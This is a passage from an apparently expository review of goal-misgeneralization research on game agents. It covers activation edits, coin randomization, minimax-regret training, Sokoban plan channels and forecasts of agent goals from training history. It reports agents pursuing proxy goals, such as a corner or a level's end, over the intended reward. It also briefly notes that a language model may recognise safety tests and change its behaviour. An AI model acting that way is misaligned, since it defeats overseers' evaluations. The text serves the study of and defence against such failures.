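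A few weeks later, a colleague challenged Turner to find a second vector that worked. Turner started from Peli's observation that the mouse is drawn more strongly to the top right when it can get closer to the corner of the board. For a maze with walls $m$, let $m^{+}$ be the same maze with an extra passage to the extreme top right. The top-right vector is

$$u=A(m^{+},c,s_0)-A(m,c,s_0)$$

The formula in the paper by Mini and colleagues subtracts in the opposite order, but their illustration of the method and Turner's account match the version above.

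Turner gave the first attempt a 30 percent chance of working, and it worked. In one maze, the unedited mouse settled on the right-hand side, well below the corner, but with the vector added it went all the way up to the corner. Over the same 100 mazes, adding the vector raised the probability of the action leading to the top right. The effect was usually smaller in small mazes, and one of them showed no effect.

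The strength of the edit mattered less than one might expect. In one maze, adding half the vector had a minor effect and adding the whole vector had a strong one. Five or ten times the vector produced roughly sensible behavior, but at 20 times the mouse increasingly went down and left. The vector could also be combined with the first one:

$$A'=A-v+u$$

Making both changes together made the mouse ignore the cheese and seek the corner more strongly. This surprised Mini and colleagues, who had expected the changes to interfere with each other.

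The important test for repairing the agent was subtracting $u$ from $A$. This did not reduce the probability that the mouse would head for the top right. If $u$ represented the pull of the corner, subtracting it should have weakened that pull and left the mouse freer to go for the cheese. Turner could not explain the result.

One possible explanation is that both vectors represent features of a maze. The cheese vector represents something already in the maze, so subtracting it removes something and adding it changes little. Most of the mazes lack the passage that the top-right vector represents, so adding that vector has an effect but subtracting it removes nothing. On this account, $u$ makes the network respond as if there were an open route at a certain place in the image, rather than strengthening or weakening a general tendency to seek the corner.

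Another of Turner's results fits this explanation. When Turner took the vector from a very small maze and added it in a large one, the mouse went to the middle. Small mazes sit in the middle of the board, so that is roughly where the small maze's top right corner would be. The explanation also implies that subtracting a suitable vector should have an effect in mazes where the corner of the board is already open. Someone could test this by scoring those mazes separately.

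### Why these edits do not fix the agent

The strongest edit suppressed the intended goal, and another strengthened the unintended one. Applying either edit in reverse had almost no effect. Clamping an activation can draw the mouse to a particular square, but a person has to choose that square, and the method works worst in the places where the mouse already tends to ignore cheese.

Suppressing cheese-seeking was much easier than strengthening it, perhaps because of how the later layers use the cheese's location. If the layer no longer indicates that location, the later layers can't use it to steer the mouse. Restoring or amplifying the signal doesn't have the opposite effect, because the later layers still determine how much weight it gets, and they seem to give it less when the cheese is far from the corner. A repair would probably have to change that weighting or remove whatever draws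 the mouse to the corner. The team did not find channels responsible for either.

Of the edits discussed so far, Betley's removal of channel 121 came closest to a repair, but the edited agent still missed the cheese in almost half of the test mazes. No edit published by Betley or Turner's team makes the mouse reliably go to the cheese wherever it is.

The edits support the view that the layer encodes the cheese's location and that later layers determine whether the agent goes there. But this understanding, though enough to break a behavior on demand, was far from enough to fix it.

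### Moving some of the coins during training

Changing the training levels has worked much better. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents that differed only in how many of their training levels had the coin in a random place. They then tested each agent on levels with moved coins and measured how often it missed the coin and ran to the end. Moving the coin in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced this failure, and moving it in more levels reduced it further.

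They also counted how often each agent died or got stuck on its own training levels, to check whether the agents had become less skillful. An agent that dies early never reaches the end of the level, so it could appear to have stopped misgeneralizing when it had only become worse at the game.

Moving the coin in two percent of levels gives the agent a lot of experience with moved coins. With 100,000 training levels, the coin is moved in 2,000. If an episode lasts about 200 steps, an agent that trains for 200 million steps plays about a million episodes, about 20,000 of them with a moved coin. In each of those, the agent can lose the entire reward by running past the coin.

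The maze agents needed much more variation. Langosco and colleagues found that enlarging the region where cheese could appear during training helped the agents on mazes with cheese anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The difference probably depends on where the exceptions are. If the cheese is always somewhere in the top-right 5-by-5 squares, going there first and then looking for it adds few or no steps to the mouse's path. A few mazes with cheese in the opposite corner would penalize that habit far more than many mazes with cheese two or three squares from the usual spot.

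However, a large region is not always necessary. In randomly selected videos, a CoinRun agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level also collects coins in other parts of the level. Running to the far end often misses a coin that is only slightly short of it, so this agent had a reason to go to the coin itself.

### Letting an algorithm choose the levels

A designer has to realize that the coin's position might matter before deciding to move it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested a way to train agents that doesn't require knowing the proxy goal beforehand. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still do badly at the intended one. A maze with cheese away from the usual corner is nearly always distinguishing.

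Their method relies on regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible result on a level. For a policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$, with expected discounted reward $V$, it is

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

Suppose cheese is worth 1 and lies 20 steps from the start, and each step of delay multiplies its value by 0.999. The best policy earns $0.999^{19}$, or about 0.98. A mouse that goes to an empty corner and stays there earns nothing, so its regret is about 0.98. If the cheese is in the corner, the same behavior is optimal and the mouse's regret is 0.

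Ordinary training maximizes average reward over a fixed mixture of levels. Let $\alpha$ now be the share of distinguishing levels in that mixture, and let rewards range from 0 to 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses no reward on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average reward is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. If one level in 1,000 is distinguishing, the wrong goal lowers average reward by at most 0.001. Training that stops within 0.001 of the best average could therefore produce an agent with the wrong goal.

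Minimax-regret training uses a second algorithm, called the adversary, to choose the mixture of levels $\Lambda$. It looks for the levels with the most regret, while the agent learns to reduce that regret:

$$\min_\pi\,\max_\Lambda\,G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

If the agent ignores cheese outside the corner, the adversary can give it more levels with cheese there until the agent stops ignoring it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum falls at most $\epsilon$ short of the best reward on any mixture of the available levels. This holds because some policy is optimal on every level, so the minimum is zero. The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't see the whole level, as in CoinRun, because there may be no single policy that does as well as possible on every level.

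When Abdel Sadek and colleagues had the adversary choose the levels where the agent earned the least, it filled its collection with mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. For most training mixtures, about 80 percent of the stored mazes were impossible, compared with about 18 percent of those from the ordinary generator. The agents learned so little that they did poorly even on ordinary mazes. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem because no agent can earn anything in an impossible maze, so regret there is zero.

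### Results and failures of minimax-regret training

Real training can only approximate this procedure. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training with two existing algorithms. Robust prioritized level replay (PLR⊥) keeps a collection of 4,096 levels where the agent seems to have high regret and trains on those. ACCEL also makes altered copies of the levels it trains on, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square. In the main experiments, these alterations could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

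Both algorithms require the best possible reward on a level. The practical version estimates it as the highest reward the agent has earned there, then subtracts the agent's recent average reward. For comparison, the researchers also supplied the exact value, computed by a program that solves each level.

The experiments used three grid-world games based on those of Langosco and colleagues. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. In the second, the cheese usually sits on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish. In the third, the mouse uses keys to open chests and earns reward only for the chests. Training levels usually have few keys and many chests, so collecting keys is a good proxy until keys become plentiful. Levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy made up between zero and 10 percent of training, and a comparison run used only those levels.

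In the corner game, ordinary training produced agents that pursued the corner unless about 10 percent of the levels were distinguishing. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1 percent, and some succeeded at lower shares. In the dish game, ordinary training also succeeded at 1 percent. The best combination, ACCEL with the exact regret, worked well in all three games at every nonzero share, down to one level in 100,000.

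These thresholds also differ from the 2 percent that helped in CoinRun, so that figure is not a general rule. In the dish game, the threshold depended on how the network received the image. Six input grids marked the dish and only one marked the cheese, which made the dish easier to learn. When only one grid marked the dish, every method did fairly well even with few distinguishing levels.

Training for longer was a poor substitute for regret-based training. With one distinguishing level in 1,000 in the dish game, ordinary training gradually overcame the problem after 200 million steps. When such levels were rarer, ordinary training produced worse agents after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million. The regret-based methods take longer per training step because they require extra play just to estimate regret. In the corner and dish games, a regret-based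 run took about 80 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 40 for ordinary training.

The regret-based methods also failed in some cases. When training included no distinguishing levels, the versions in the main experiments had nothing to amplify, and their agents pursued the proxy. In the keys game, ACCEL with the practical estimate of regret did worse than ordinary training. When chests are rare, an agent seldom earns a high reward by chance, so its best past reward can be far below the maximum possible. The algorithm then underestimates regret on the levels where the agent most needs practice. Even some of the better agents in the corner game did badly when the cheese was in particular positions.

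In a further experiment, ACCEL could move the cheese to a random place, or change whether keys or chests were scarce. It then prevented misgeneralization even when none of the original training levels distinguished the true goal from the proxy. The designer has to let the algorithm change the cheese's position, but does not have to know that the corner is a proxy.

### What each repair requires in advance

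The activation edits require the most specific knowledge. Turner's team had to know that cheese mattered to build the cheese vector, and had to produce a matching image without it. For the top-right vector, they had to know already that the mouse was attracted to that corner. An edit meant as a repair would also require knowing which of the agent's tendencies is mistaken. This knowledge was available because Langosco and colleagues had already watched the agent fail.

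To move some of the coins, a designer has to suspect that an agent might confuse the coin with the end of the level, and needs a level generator that can separate the two. Nobody needs to know whether a particular agent has confused them, or where in the network the confusion lies. If the suspicion is wrong, moving the coins does little harm, since an agent that already pursues the coin can collect it on the altered levels too.

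Minimax-regret training requires less advance knowledge of the proxy, but the adversary must be able to find or create levels that expose the mistake, and the estimate of the best possible reward must be reasonably accurate. In effect, the method tests the agent's behavior throughout training and gives it more practice on the levels it fails.

Both training repairs also depend on the reward being correct on the unusual levels. This is easy to ensure in these games, because cheese is worth the same wherever it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that in practice a reward may be wrong in such rare cases, since its designer may never have considered them. An adversary that selects levels with high regret would then give the agent extra training on the levels where the reward is wrong.

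## Later maze and puzzle agents forecast from internals or from training history

Most of the detailed findings about CoinRun and the cheese maze come from one or two networks each. If retraining an agent with a different random seed changes what it pursues, an account that is correct for one network may be wrong for another. In 2023, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified maze game to see whether this happens.

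### An apparent preference for shape

The work started from an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent usually went to the gem, as if it had learned "yellow" rather than "line". This evidence was weaker than it looked because the agent often could not see the red line. When the game shrinks its picture to 64 by 64 pixels, the line disappears in about half of the levels and the gem in about a fifth.

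Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects in pure colors and used only 5-by-5 mazes without dead ends. This cut each training run from 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes, so they could train 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Each agent played 1,000 test levels, each with two objects. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20 percent of the time, so they treated choosing an object 80 percent of the time as a full preference.

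Most agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as before. But when the line was green, many chose it over the gem, which looks like a preference for shape. The proposed explanation is that each agent happens to detect the line by either its red or its green values, since pure yellow is full red and full green with no blue.

An agent that uses only green values cannot distinguish a green line from the yellow line it saw in training. It therefore takes the green line over a yellow gem and appears to prefer shape. The same agent cannot detect a red line on a black background, so it takes the yellow gem over a red line and appears to prefer color. An agent that uses only red values does the opposite in both tests.

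Ramanauskas and Şimşek reached this explanation by changing the inputs and retraining, without looking inside any network. Some of their further tests support it. The textured backgrounds have unevenly distributed colors, and when the researchers replaced them with plain black, the results for red and green lines became much more alike. An agent's preference between a green and a red line also accounted for 56 percent of the variation in its preference between a yellow gem and a red line. One behavioral test can therefore partly forecast another, though the researchers had expected a closer relationship.

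Ramanauskas and Şimşek also wrongly predicted that agents trained to reach a pure red line on black would not misgeneralize, because these agents could learn only from the red values. A yellow line has the same red values as the training line, so the agents should have preferred it to a red gem. Instead, the 100 agents split about evenly between the two, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek can't explain why. Some agents may have learned to treat green as a sign that an object is not the goal. Inspecting the first layer could help explain the split, because its weights act directly on the color values.

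Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A sample of 30 agents would have about a 6 percent chance of including one this rare. That agent's training differed from the others' only in the random seed, so predicting its behavior requires testing or inspecting that particular network.

### Plans stored in a Sokoban network

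In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026) studied a network that plans its pushes many moves ahead. Unlike the CoinRun and cheese-maze agents, this network has a memory, because its three main layers carry activations over from one move to the next. Each layer has 32 channels and runs three times before every move. The network trained for 2 billion steps on 10-by-10 levels with four boxes.

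The team inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that 59 store parts of a plan. They call these path channels. In a path channel for pushing boxes right, a high activation at a square means that the agent will push a box right when it is on that square. Other path channels store the agent's own movements or combine several directions. Some hold moves for roughly the next ten steps and others hold later ones, so the network can plan to push two boxes through the same square in different directions.

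The weights show how a plan develops:

1. The network activates path channels at squares near the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Convolutions extend these activations one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Continuing straight gets more weight than turning.
3. Obstacles produce negative activations. These can spread back along a path and erase it, which lets another route develop.
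4. If two directions compete at the same square, the stronger activation suppresses the weaker one.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this reading by editing activations. Erasing what the 59 path channels carried over from the previous move cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent. Erasing it in the other 37 channels cut the share by 10.5 percent, while erasing it in 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3 percent. The team also tried to make the agent take a different action by rewriting its plan. Over 10,000 moves, this worked 86.3 percent of the time with the box channels and 53.2 percent with the channels for the agent's own movement. It worked about 99 percent of the time with channels that hold only the next action, but these are so close to the output that this result is weak evidence about planning.

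A separate experiment tested the erasing step. When a plan had just weakened next to a negative activation, the experimenters forced that activation to be positive. This prevented the weakening 85.1 percent of the time in the long-term channels but only 48.9 percent in the short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

The path channels also predict what the unedited network will do. The team scored each channel by how reliably it was more active where a given move later happened than where it didn't. Short-term channels scored well for moves up to ten steps ahead, and long-term channels for later moves, up to the end of the episode. The cheese-tracking channels had shown only where the cheese was, not whether the mouse would go there. But a tester can read a plan only once the network is running on the level, and if the simulation takes little compute, the tester could let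 the episode finish instead. Advance warning would be more useful where a bad move does real damage.

### Longer routes and larger Sokoban levels

The game deducts 0.1 from the reward at every step, so shorter solutions earn more, but the path channels do not record the length of a route. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the network usually takes the shorter route because plans extend at a fixed speed, so a shorter one is finished sooner. If so, the network should take a longer route when the plan for that route is closer to completion.

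To test this, they inserted two partial plans into the network's memory, for routes of length 13 and 7. The network chose the longer route when both plans were two squares short of the target, but the shorter route when the longer plan was three squares short and the shorter plan two. This is a successful edit prediction, and it shows a small gap between the reward and what the network learned. Because the plans were artificial, it is not yet a forecast about ordinary play. Levels with a long straight route and a shorter winding one would test the unedited network, since its plans extend more strongly along straight lines.

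Earlier work had shown that the network could solve some levels much larger than those in training but failed on others, such as zigzag levels more than 15 squares wide. The team also explained these failures by showing that activations in the path channels fade as a plan gets longer. As a simplified picture, suppose each extension multiplies the activation by $g$, so its strength after $n$ squares is $g^n$. With $g=0.9$, the strength is 0.35 after 10 squares but only 0.04 after 30. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise $g$ to 1.08, and the activation would no longer fade.

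When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2, the agent solved zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide and another difficult layout up to 40 by 40. Larger factors can make the plan unstable. Their main text gives a factor of 1.4 for a 40-by-40 level, but their appendix shows a plan stuck in a loop at that setting.

Hilton and colleagues had left open whether editing could improve an agent, and in this case it did. But the edit fixed a lack of skill rather than a wrong goal, and the failure was known before it was explained. The network's final layers also accept only 10-by-10 boards, so the team replaced them with a small readout on larger boards. On ordinary levels, this readout correctly predicts the network's next action 77.9 percent of the time.

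Four networks retrained with different seeds developed similar path channels and extended plans in the same way, so this account depends less on a single training run than the findings about color do. But Taufeeque and colleagues still can't explain when the network switches from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. Someone reading the path channels would see the new plan, but couldn't have predicted it from the level's layout.

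### A maze agent with several targets

The Heist agent's channels are less neatly separated and respond to several objects at different strengths. The locks normally force the agent to collect the blue, green and red keys in that order. The researcher who trained it built a cross-shaped maze without locks and put one of the keys or the gem in each arm. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93 percent of the time. Following the key order was necessary in training but served no purpose here, so the habit revealed by this behavioral test resembles a proxy goal.

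Some channels in the network have strongly negative activations in the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an object, the activations around the object rise to near zero. In one channel of the last convolutional layer, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end.

If these negative regions mark places to visit, setting them to zero should make the agent ignore those places. The researcher zeroed them in three arms of the cross, and the agent always went to the fourth, although every path was still open. Editing only 13 of the layer's 32 channels kept the agent out of a chosen arm whichever object was there, so the channels seem to mark locations rather than particular objects.

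This doesn't explain why the blue key comes first, since all the remaining targets have negative regions. One hint is that a cruder edit, adding 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer, made the agent take the green key first 94 percent of the time. Activations normally rise as the agent collects objects, so the addition may imitate a later stage of the game, when the green key is next. However, subtracting 5.8 made the agent take the red key first 52 percent of the time, which this doesn't explain. The researcher could not easily predict which target a given number would produce.

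The experiment with the cleared arms is a good prediction of an edit's effect, but none of these results forecast the unedited agent's choices. In ordinary play, a simple readout from one of the later convolutional layers identified the current target with 99.3 percent accuracy. A useful next test would be whether that readout also identifies the 7 percent of runs in the maze without locks where the agent doesn't take the blue key first. Most of the results come from a single saved copy of the network, and the roles of individual channels drifted during training.

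### Predicting preferences from the training sequence

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) predict what an agent will pursue from a description of its training rather than from its network's internals. They trained 298 agents with PPO to find colored shapes in 8-by-8 mazes. Some agents trained on one object, such as a red cross, and others trained on one object and then another. Some training mazes contained a distractor that earned no reward. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

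They tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. The objects included one color and two shapes that had never been part of a goal. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than color. Agents often stayed attracted to features of an early goal after training on a new one. If the two goals shared a feature, agents became more attracted to that feature and less attracted to the new goal's other feature than they would have been otherwise.

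Their method, latent policy gradients, represents an agent by ten numbers, $w$, instead of the 4.8 million parameters of its network. An object is a list $\phi$ of ten entries, one for each color and shape, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the rest. The value of an object to the agent is

$$v(\phi)=\phi\cdot Sw$$

where the matrix $S$ describes how easily agents learn each feature and how much learning one affects another. When objects $a$ and $b$ are both in the maze, the predicted probability of reaching $a$ first is

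$$\frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a}+e^{v_b}+1}$$

where the 1 represents reaching neither.

The method simulates training by adjusting $w$ until the training goal is attractive enough. A constant $\tau$ sets that level, so that in a stage without distractors the adjustment ends when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$. The result is approximately

$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot Sw}{|S^{\mathsf T}\phi|^2}\,S^{\mathsf T}\phi$$

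For a second stage, the simulation starts from the numbers that the first stage produced.

In the simplest case, $S$ is the identity matrix, $1/\tau=2$ and all ten numbers start at zero. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 1 each. If the next goal is a black cross, "cross" already has a value of 1, so "black" and "cross" gain only 0.5 each. The agent ends with 1 for red, 1.5 for cross and 0.5 for black, whereas training on a black cross alone would have given black a value of 1. This reproduces all three effects of earlier goals. It also predicts that the agent, if offered a red ring and a black ring, will reach the red one first in about 51 percent of episodes and the black one first in 31 percent, even though its latest goal was a black cross.

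The formula also suggests how an agent might divide credit between features that always occur together, such as CoinRun's coin and wall. If $S$ has only diagonal entries, $s_c$ for the coin and $s_w$ for the wall, and both values start at zero, then the coin's share of the total is

$$\frac{s_c^2}{s_c^2+s_w^2}$$

If the wall's entry were three times the coin's, the coin would get a tenth of the credit. Researchers would have to estimate these entries from other agents, including some tested with the coin away from the wall.

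### How accurate the forecasts from training are

Brown and Young report two kinds of accuracy. The higher figure, 89.73 percent, is for predictions based on an agent's behavior, not on its training sequence. They scored each object for each agent using that agent's choices in three quarters of the pairs, then used the scores to predict its choices in the remaining quarter. The result shows that an agent's preferences are fairly consistent, but the method requires many runs of that agent.

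For prediction from training, Brown and Young report 87.71 percent accuracy when "neither" counts as a possible outcome, and 79.03 percent when they consider only the choice between the two objects. Both figures exclude near-ties. Ignoring "neither" can't change which object the model favors, so the gap probably comes from which pairs count as near-ties. The 79.03 percent figure is the better comparison with 89.73 percent, because the fitted scores also predict a choice between two objects. Brown and Young calculated both training-based figures on the agents they used to fit the model, so the figures don't measure accuracy on new agents.

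For agents left out of the fitting, Brown and Young report only a loss, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones, so lower is better. The table compares their model with simpler ones on held-out training sequences, and on two-stage agents after fitting the models only to one-stage agents.

| Model | Held-out sequences | Fitted on one stage, tested on two |
|---|---|---|
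| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Same model, ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Same model, using only the last goal | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| All three outcomes equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The model's loss on held-out sequences is 58 percent lower than the loss from assuming equal probabilities, and almost the same as its loss on the agents used for fitting (0.151). These forecasts about unseen agents don't require inspecting or running them. Most of the improvement comes from knowing which goals an agent trained on, and only a little comes from knowing their order.

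The method still depends on behavioral tests, because fitting its 57 parameters required data on other agents' choices, and the full set of tests included more than 8 million episodes. The mouse's distance regression also relied on many recorded runs, but it generalized to new mazes for one agent, whereas this method generalizes to new agents. Someone also has to list the relevant features beforehand. Brown and Young varied color and shape, so their model cannot represent a preference for a location such as the top-right corner.

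A forecast from training history is the same for two agents trained on the same sequence with different random seeds, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that such agents can have different preferences. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so their results don't separate errors in the forecasting model from differences due to chance. Repeating the same training sequence with 100 seeds would show how much of an agent's behavior its training history can predict. Internal evidence could help predict the rest, since it comes from the particular network.

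### Comparing internal and behavioral forecasts

The 2025 review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* says that accurately predicting a model's behavior in new situations is difficult, and "arguably impossible", without understanding its internals. It argues that a finite set of tests can't cover unforeseen circumstances. Brown and Young's results show that "impossible" is too strong, at least for small agents and a known list of features. But their method doesn't cover unforeseen features either, so the review's concern about finite tests still applies.

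According to the review, understanding the mechanisms behind an agent's plans should help predict its behavior across many contexts. The review also discusses listing all of a network's components and checking that none could produce a certain harmful behavior. The list would have to be complete, which is hard to achieve when several channels carry the same signal, as they do for saws in CoinRun. The review describes a mathematical proof of desired behavior in a large, general system as well beyond current interpretability.

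*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a language model may recognize a safety test and change its behavior, and that its outputs alone often won't reveal this. This is another reason to examine a model's internals. The game agents show no sign of recognizing tests, so they are relatively easy to test by their behavior.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the activations and the behavior of a language model agent navigating a grid described in text. From the activations they recovered a rough map of the agent's position and the goal, and the agent's actions were broadly consistent with that map. Behavioral tests showed that the agent was also drawn to a key it didn't need. In grids with no door to unlock, it picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent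 of its mistaken moves went towards the key. They did not test whether the activations could have forecast this attraction.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) directly compared predictions made with and without interpretability tools. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as approving a purchase only if details in a description meet certain conditions. A separate AI system saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the others. In some trials, it also received one interpretability tool's output on the same ten inputs.

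For the models that had learned to explain their rule truthfully, asking for the explanation worked at least as well as any internal tool. When the models gave no explanation or a misleading one, gradient-based tools improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and several other tools gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what internal evidence can add. Let $I$ be the information, in natural units, that a tool's output provides about the model's next answer beyond the observed decisions, any explanation and the new input. The best achievable accuracy can then rise by at most

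$$\sqrt{I/2}$$

so a tool that only repeats what the tests already showed can't improve the forecast. Their analysis suggests that gradients helped because they indicated which details affected the decision, while most of the other tools mainly reflected which details were in the input. The CoinRun coin detector had the same weakness as a guide to behavior.

The gain of 3 to 5 points is for new inputs of the same kind as the ten examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether internal tools would be better or worse at predicting what a model does when its situation changes.
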